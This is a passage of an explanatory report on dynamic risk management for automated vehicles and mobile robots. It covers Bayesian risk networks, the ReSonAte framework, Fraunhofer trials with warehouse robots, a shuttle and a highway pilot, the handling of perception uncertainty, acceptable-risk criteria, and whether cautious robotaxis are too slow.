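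Common behaviour is fairly easy to measure. If drivers brake in 5% of cases without a pedestrian, they would brake in about 10 of 200 recorded approaches, give or take 3, which is enough to rule out a true value of 20%. But the table doubles in size with every additional yes-or-no sign. Ten signs that all influence braking directly produce 1,024 combinations, and recording 200 approaches for each would require more than 200,000 in total. Some combinations, such as a child near the road in fog at night, may hardly appear in any recording, and these rare combinations may well be among the most dangerous. Experts then have to estimate the missing values or simplify the network.

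The network is meant to build on the design-time hazard analysis, which already links possible harm to driving situations. Schneider and colleagues describe DRA as a partly dynamic version of this analysis, and the SINADRA monitor models how the risk parameters vary with features of the situation. If engineers link the parts of the network to the hazards they came from, a reviewer can check whether the network covers every hazard and see why it includes a particular sign. Reich, Schneider and others made such links formally in a 2022 study of mobile logistics robots. The links help to show that the model is complete, but they cannot show that a particular value in it, such as 0.05, is correct.

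Haupt's doctoral thesis from Kaiserslautern, *Shifting Risk Assessment from Design Time to Runtime for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2025), gets from hazard analysis to runtime risk differently, by combining predefined safety rules with ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the things in a traffic scene and their relations. Haupt applied the method to a motorway pilot in simulated scenarios and used it to determine suitable safety integrity values. Such rules are probably easier to review than a large table of probabilities, but they are less suited to expressing that a driver will brake in one case out of five.

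### Acting on the estimate

A risk estimate improves performance only if the vehicle uses it to drive differently, for example by keeping its speed when the crossing ahead is empty. Some predictions will be wrong, so the vehicle also needs a backup. Schneider and colleagues suggest placing risk prediction on top of simpler rules, with a conventionally engineered last line of defence that should rarely have to act.

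A backup such as automatic emergency braking makes it harder to judge the network's predictions by the number of collisions. A network that underestimates risk might cause no additional collisions, because the emergency brake can still prevent them. The number of emergency brakings is therefore as important as the number of collisions, because a car that often brakes at full force has gained little performance.

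The backup emergency brake also needs enough distance to work. In Wolf's scenario, it would help only if the road allowed braking at 6.4 m/s². The vehicle must therefore always keep the distance the brake needs, even when the prediction is favourable.

### ReSonAte and other approaches

ReSonAte, a framework from Vanderbilt University, also estimates risk at runtime, but it concentrates on how well the vehicle's own protections are working. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, start from bow-tie diagrams, which safety engineers use to show how a threat can lead to an accident and which barriers can stop it. In their example, the threats are pedestrians and other vehicles in the car's path. The first barrier is the driving software, and the second is automatic emergency braking. With R₁ and R₂ for the frequency of the two threats and b for the probability that a barrier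 works, the collision rate is

[R₁ (1 − b₁) + R₂ (1 − b₂)] × (1 − b₃)

Suppose that each threat appears once every ten minutes, the driving software handles 95% of them, and emergency braking handles 90% of the rest. The rate is then 0.001 collisions per minute. If a blurred camera reduces the software's success to 80%, the rate rises to 0.004. In DRM terms, ReSonAte assesses risk and capability together.

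Hartsell and colleagues estimated the barrier probabilities from simulated drives, including 300 for the driving software's response to other vehicles. They compared predicted and actual collisions in 608 simulated runs in CARLA, with varying weather and camera faults. Their changing estimates fitted the collisions clearly better than a single fixed rate, even though they calculated that rate from the same collisions. The framework tended to overestimate the risk when it predicted more than one collision per minute.

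This test is stronger evidence than the SINADRA demonstration in the same simulator, because it checks the predictions against what happened. It shows that ReSonAte can distinguish bad conditions from good ones. But the simulated car averaged 0.83 collisions per minute, so the test provides little evidence of ReSonAte's accuracy at the tiny collision rates of real traffic. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that rare accidents would require a different way of choosing the simulated scenes.

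Risk awareness also takes computing time. The risk calculation needed only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its data increased the time for each cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels more than 5 metres in that extra time, which could cancel much of the benefit of better information.

ReSonAte assumes that its barriers share no causes of failure. Shared causes can make redundant parts much less effective, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which uses Bayesian networks at design time to estimate residual risk. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both miss it once in 10,000 cases. But if heavy spray is present a tenth of the time and raises each failure rate to 8%, with the overall averages still at 1%, both miss it more than six times as often. If the engineers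 have identified spray as a shared cause, a Bayesian network can include it as a common parent of both failures.

In *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, Talluri, Madsen and Weidl (2025) use a network that follows a situation over time to detect cars cutting in. In simulated high-speed scenarios, 9.2% of runs with their network ended in a crash, compared with 10.6% for RSS and 25.3% for the human-driver model they set out to improve. At low speeds RSS did slightly better, with crashes in 5.5% of runs against the network's 6.8%. The network recognises a lane change at least 1.5 seconds earlier than the human-driver model, but it relies on sideways speed and distance, so the other car has already started to move. The results therefore do not test SINADRA's central idea of predicting behaviour from its causes.

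Other researchers doubt that context should take priority over motion. *Context-aware Risk Assessment and Its Application* (2025) criticises many earlier methods for neglecting the vehicle's own motion or direct collision factors such as excessive speed, and calls for an interpretable index that combines several kinds of information. *LADRI* (2024) describes its aims as similar to SINADRA's but predicts risk with machine learning from on-board sensor data. Such a model may find patterns that no expert would have included, but engineers can inspect and correct individual probabilities in a Bayesian network, which is much harder to do in a trained neural network.

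SINADRA has also been used outside road traffic. *Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in the EU project SESAME, in drones that search for people after disasters. When the drone's person detection is uncertain, SINADRA estimates how serious it would be to have missed somebody. The drone scans the area again if the estimate is high and otherwise moves on, which saves time and battery. The project reports 91% availability and 99.8% search accuracy, but these figures are for a platform with several safety technologies, so they do not isolate SINADRA's contribution.

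## Trials with robots, a shuttle and highway driving

Fraunhofer IESE and its partners have applied DRM to warehouse robots, a shuttle bus in pedestrian zones and motorway driving. The warehouse project produced the most concrete result.

### Warehouse robots for Hitachi

Autonomous mobile robots carry goods through aisles that workers also use. In *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency*, Reich, Gerber and colleagues (2022) describe two usual ways to protect the workers. Either the operator separates workers and robots completely, or a robot stops whenever its planned path overlaps a risk area around a worker. The size of this area reflects a worst-case assumption about where the worker might go. Schneider is one of the paper's seven authors, four of whom are from IESE and three from Hitachi.

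As an illustration, a robot that drives at 1.5 m/s, reacts in half a second and brakes at 1 m/s² needs about 1.9 metres and two seconds to stop. A worker walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 3.2 metres in that time, so the robot has to react when the worker is 5.1 metres away. If the worker is walking ahead of the robot in the same direction and at worst stops suddenly, 1.9 metres is enough.

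The robot can use the shorter distance only when there is good reason to expect that the worker will not turn round. The team therefore combined SINADRA risk models with ConSerts for the robot's own capabilities. According to Fraunhofer's 2023 press release, such a system can use people's current task or earlier movements at the same location to estimate how likely they are to enter a machine's path.

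The team evaluated the method on a simulated example. Fraunhofer IESE reports a predicted 20% cut in the robots' movement time when people and robots move in similar directions. This prediction does not cover crossing paths or time spent loading and waiting. For example, a robot that spends 30% of its shift moving in the favourable conditions would save 6% of the shift.

IESE reports the 20% figure without a rate of collisions or near misses, so the case for safety rests on the engineering argument. The simulation also could not show how real workers behave around faster robots. Workers might learn to trust the robots and step out more carelessly.

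Whether Hitachi deployed the method is less clear than Fraunhofer's publicity suggests. In August 2023, Rasmus Adler of IESE said that DRM worked very well in simple environments like warehouses and that Hitachi planned to equip its driverless forklifts with it. IESE also reports that Hitachi adopted the model-based engineering approach in a development project and will transfer it to others. Neither statement shows that Hitachi has put forklifts with DRM into service. Hitachi also has its own technology for the same purpose, which it calls "symbiotic safety" in *Provides new safety functions through a cyber-physical system*, so a safer Hitachi forklift would not by itself be evidence that it uses DRM.

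Fraunhofer IKS's *Infrastructure sensors for safe, automated forklifts* reports a second Fraunhofer result for Hitachi, which is easy to confuse with this one. Simulated forklifts crossed an intersection in 30% less time on average and avoided all collisions with help from sensors installed in the warehouse, which can cover areas that a forklift cannot see.

### A shuttle among pedestrians

People in a pedestrian zone have no work task that a vehicle could use to predict their movements. IESE and the robotics laboratory RRLab set out to build models of behaviour and risk into automated driving functions and find out how much this could improve performance. RRLab names a simulation and a real autonomous shuttle bus as the test platforms.

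Posture is one possible clue. Software can reduce a camera image of a person to a skeleton of joints, such as shoulders, hips and knees. The skeleton can show which way the person is facing and whether they are about to take a step.

A shuttle that drives at 10 km/h, reacts in half a second and brakes at 2 m/s², gently enough for standing passengers, would take 1.9 seconds to stop. A pedestrian can walk about 2.6 metres in that time, so in the worst case the shuttle must brake for anybody ahead who is within 2.6 metres of its path. In a narrow street, that means nearly everybody. If a person with their back to the path needs a full second to turn round and set off, the distance shrinks to 1.2 metres. The shuttle could then pass many people it would otherwise have to stop for, but it would have to keep checking, because seeing that someone is facing away rules out a step towards the path for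 only about a second.

In 2022, Jan, Wolf, Berns, Reich and Wellstein, working without Schneider, integrated skeleton models into a control framework called REACTION. The framework is behaviour-based: many small components run in parallel, each with its own goal, and a network weighs them against each other. Wolf argues that such networks are very good at trading off contradictory goals because they allow intermediate states. For example, a shuttle could slow down slightly for somebody who begins to turn, instead of being limited to driving or stopping.

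Wolf, who co-wrote the study, calls the early results promising but gives no figures. RRLab's project description gives the aims but not the results. A convincing test would compare the shuttle's average speed and unnecessary stops with and without posture data, and count the pedestrians wrongly predicted to stay put. It would also have to include crowds, where posture data is most needed but people block the camera's view of each other's joints.

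### LOPAAS and the highway pilot

LOPAAS (Layers of Protection Architecture for Autonomous Systems) was the largest of the three projects. IESE, Fraunhofer IKS and the University of York announced it in *Autonomous systems require a paradigm shift in safety engineering* (2021), and an internal Fraunhofer programme funded it. IESE contributed DRM, with Adler as its project manager. IKS worked on recognising situations with AI and monitoring the uncertainties, and York worked on systematic safety arguments.

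The project covered robotaxis and shuttles as well as highway pilots, which drive private cars on well-mapped motorway sections in simple weather. The partners studied their safety concepts in specific highway-pilot scenarios.

LOPAAS ended on 11 June 2024. Fraunhofer IESE's *Groundbreaking safety standards for autonomous systems* (2024) lists a reference safety architecture, safety cases for autonomous systems and contributions to standards, including ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the German specification DIN SPEC 92005 on uncertainty in AI. Adler said that vehicles could now react flexibly to unexpected events, such as a sudden obstacle. The announcement gives no measurements of speed, braking rate or collisions to support this, so LOPAAS is evidence of progress in engineering methods but not of faster or safer driving.

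Carmakers have brought more limited systems to market. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the work behind BMW's first approved Level 3 system, which drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into performance targets for its AI components, but according to the paper, nobody had done so for Level 3 systems.

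### Whether a risk estimate can carry safety responsibility

A vehicle that drives faster because of a risk estimate can hurt somebody if the estimate is wrong. The estimate depends on learned perception, which engineers cannot assure the way they assure conventional software. They train a neural network to recognise people because nobody can fully specify what a person looks like in a camera image, so there is no complete specification to check the network against.

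The BMW paper gives the example of a car that must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and estimate their distance to within 1 metre. Intensive testing will always turn up cases in which it fails. ISO 26262 expects engineers to resolve every error they find, which is impossible here.

Schneider and colleagues accept this and rely on layers of protection, in which a simple, conventionally engineered last layer backs up the risk prediction. The outer layers can then use learned models without high safety integrity, because the last layer is responsible for safety. In a basic version, the last layer could be a distance sensor that triggers full braking.

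This arrangement limits how much DRM can improve performance. The car in the traffic-jam example can stop from 130 km/h within 100 metres on a dry road, but it needs about 181 metres at the 4 m/s² assumed for a wet one. If the last layer has no information on whether the road is wet, the car has to keep 181 metres free. The outer layers can make the ride smoother, but they cannot let the car drive faster. If they are allowed to shorten the distance, they too become responsible for safety.

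ConSerts offer a partial solution because engineers can assure them with ordinary methods. A friction monitor of sufficient integrity could signal to the last layer that the road is dry. Ordinary methods cannot assure a prediction that the driver ahead will probably not brake, which is the kind SINADRA was built to make. The problem is much smaller in a warehouse, where a robot can stop within two metres and a cautious last layer causes little delay, which may be why DRM has advanced furthest there.

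One of IESE's two methods for dealing with the uncertainty of learned perception is the uncertainty wrapper, software that surrounds a learned model without changing it and estimates how likely the current output is to be wrong. In his 2022 talk, Schneider distinguished three causes of uncertainty: limits of the model itself, poor input, as in rain, and use of the vehicle outside the conditions for which engineers tested the model. To estimate uncertainty from poor input, the wrapper uses a decision tree that sorts labelled test cases into groups, for instance by rain and distance, and takes the error rate from each group.

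Suppose a detector missed 3 of 100 pedestrians in one such group. With 95% confidence, the true miss rate is below 8%. If it missed none of the 100, that limit would fall to 3%, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 cases from that group without a miss. A wrapper can therefore warn the vehicle when perception is poor, but showing that perception is good enough would take a very large amount of data.

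Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty is often so high that the vehicle would react too frequently. They point to methods that combine estimates from several moments. If the probability of each miss were 8% and misses were independent, the probability of three in a row would be only 0.05%. In fog, misses are not independent because the same fog affects every image.

The other method, SafeML, checks whether the vehicle is still in familiar conditions. During training, it stores how the values of the input data are distributed. During operation it collects a sample, compares the two distributions with a statistical distance and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. One common distance is

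D = max over x of |F_train(x) − F_now(x)|

where F(x) is the share of data with a value of x or less. If 10% of the training images were darker than a certain level and 60% of the current ones are, D is at least 0.5.

SafeML is practical on the road because it does not require knowing the correct output, but it has to collect a sample first. If it collects 50 images at ten per second, a car at 130 km/h travels 180 metres before the comparison is complete. A single strange object, such as a person carrying a mattress, hardly changes the sample's distribution.

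Neither method removes the dependence that Wolf describes. The risk layer relies on the nominal function's perception of the surroundings. If that perception misses a pedestrian, the planner does not brake and the risk layer detects no problem. The fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how errors can build on each other. According to IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), the test vehicle first had difficulty identifying the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, and then failed to predict that she would cross its path.

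A last layer with its own sensor would avoid this shared failure, but Wolf doubts that such a simple device is enough, because it ignores the wider situation. In his example, an off-road vehicle climbing a slope detects an obstacle. Collision avoidance slows the vehicle, which loses traction, begins to slide and may roll over. It might be better to hit the obstacle and bring the vehicle to a safe state later, as expert drivers do. A last layer that always brakes would make things worse here. On a motorway, braking is more often right, though hard braking in dense traffic can also cause a collision.

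BMW's framework instead makes learned perception part of the safety argument, using redundancy and statistics. In an illustrative example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. Over 1,000 encounters, one sensor never fails, another fails once and the third fails twice. If their failures are independent, the predicted probability that the car fails to react is about 1 in 90,000. Testing only whether the complete car reacts would take about 100 times as much data to reach the same estimate. The approach still needs independence, or a good model of shared causes, and Wolf objects that the risk layer and the planner lack this.

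### How much risk a machine may accept

Even a perfect risk estimate would not settle how much risk the vehicle may take. In the SafeTRANS abstract *Künstliche Moral im dynamischen Risikomanagement* ("Artificial morality in dynamic risk management"), Adler writes that in a conventional system, engineers program the answer explicitly, or the question never comes up because the system only follows a person's instructions. An autonomous system faces too many situations for engineers to decide each one in advance. How it reduces risks, balances them and weighs them against benefits is part of what he calls its artificial morality.

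The issue Adler raises is more ordinary than the familiar dilemmas in which a car must choose whom to hit. An example is whether a shuttle should pass a group of children at 10 or 15 km/h. He says that the system's choices have to agree with individual and social values, and that researchers still have to develop methods to achieve this.

A 2022 EU regulation requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria for automated driving systems. In *Risk Management Core*, Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) explain why existing standards give manufacturers little help with this. For driver assistance, the reference was a human driver's abilities. ISO 26262 prescribes measures for each integrity level but doesn't specify what risk is acceptable or how much each measure reduces risk. The seven authors include Reich of IESE but not Schneider.

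In the framework by Salem and colleagues, engineers identify hazardous events, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and compare the result with a stated limit. They separately assess how much a safety measure reduces risk and how reliably it works. An emergency brake may work almost every time and still reduce risk very little if it engages too late. Salem and colleagues apply the framework to an example scenario but leave society to negotiate the limit, which dynamic risk management needs before it can make any decision.

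One popular criterion is a positive risk balance, which requires an automated vehicle to pose no more risk than a human driver. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* adopts it for BMW's system. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* objects that a statistical average is too abstract and that developers also have to address places and groups with concentrated risk. For example, a fleet could reduce serious injuries from ten to six while those to pedestrians rise from two to four, which would improve the average but be unfair to pedestrians.

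An average is also hard to turn into a limit for a single decision. If a car is allowed to cause one serious injury in 10 million hours and makes 1,000 risky decisions an hour, the allowed risk per decision averages one in 10 billion. Engineers cannot test individual predictions to that level, so they would have to set limits for groups of situations and check the total later.

### Whether cautious vehicles are too slow

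Fraunhofer argues for DRM partly on the premise that people will not accept slow automated vehicles. The 2023 press release credits the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, with finding that self-driving cars safer than human drivers would be slower and less comfortable, and so less accepted. The IIHS study, *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020), does not support this. It sorted crashes by the driver errors that contributed to them, and did not measure the speed of automated cars or what passengers thought of them.

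According to IIHS, the researchers examined more than 5,000 police-reported crashes. Perception errors alone accounted for 23% and incapacitated drivers for 10%, so better sensors and constant attention might prevent about a third. To prevent the rest, cars would have to put safety before speed and convenience when these conflict. The researchers advise accepting the loss of speed. They also recommend that cars drive more slowly than people do where there are many pedestrians or visibility is low, which is close to what DRM is meant to do.

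Robotaxis provide more direct evidence that caution has drawbacks. In the interview study *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), Chinese passengers identified overly cautious driving as one of the main problems. In a comparison of 50 trips reported by Futurism, rides with Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, took about 34 minutes on average, while the same rides with Uber or Lyft took about 15. The sample is small, and a robotaxi may be slow because of its route as well as its driving style.

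Other drivers also seem to take advantage of cautious cars. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cases in which a human driver cut in ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 cases ahead of a human-driven one. The median gap was 7.58 metres for Waymo cars and 9.57 metres for human-driven cars, and a difference remained when they matched the speeds. The effect is statistically small, and it is impossible to tell from the gaps alone whether drivers recognised the Waymo and counted on it to yield. Still, the result supports the concern that leaving a large safety margin can encourage other drivers to cut into it.

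Even so, Waymo had opened its service to the public in 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. That month it completed a record of about 1.5 million driverless rides in California, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. In Wuhan, where robotaxis have operated widely since early 2024, the survey *From Trial to Deployment* (2025) found considerable trust and acceptance, although 60% of respondents had already used a robotaxi and may have been favourably inclined. This evidence supports a weaker premise than Fraunhofer's, namely that passengers dislike excessive caution but many ride anyway.

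Waymo has also changed its driving style. electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025) reports that passengers noticed less hesitation and quicker overtaking, and that the company confirmed it had adjusted its software. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Waymo says it wanted to make its cars "confidently assertive". One reported result was a car that slowed at an intersection without stopping completely.

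Waymo also reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 100 million driverless miles. This figure does not separate cautious from more assertive driving, so it cannot show how the change affected safety. Steiner (2026), in *Intelligent Vehicle Dependability and Security*, lists further objections from dependability experts: the cars drive at low speeds in favourable conditions, an unknown number of people assist them remotely, and miles alone do not show how many difficult situations they encountered. Waymo cars also got stuck during a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, a loss of availability that had little to do with how assertively they normally drive.
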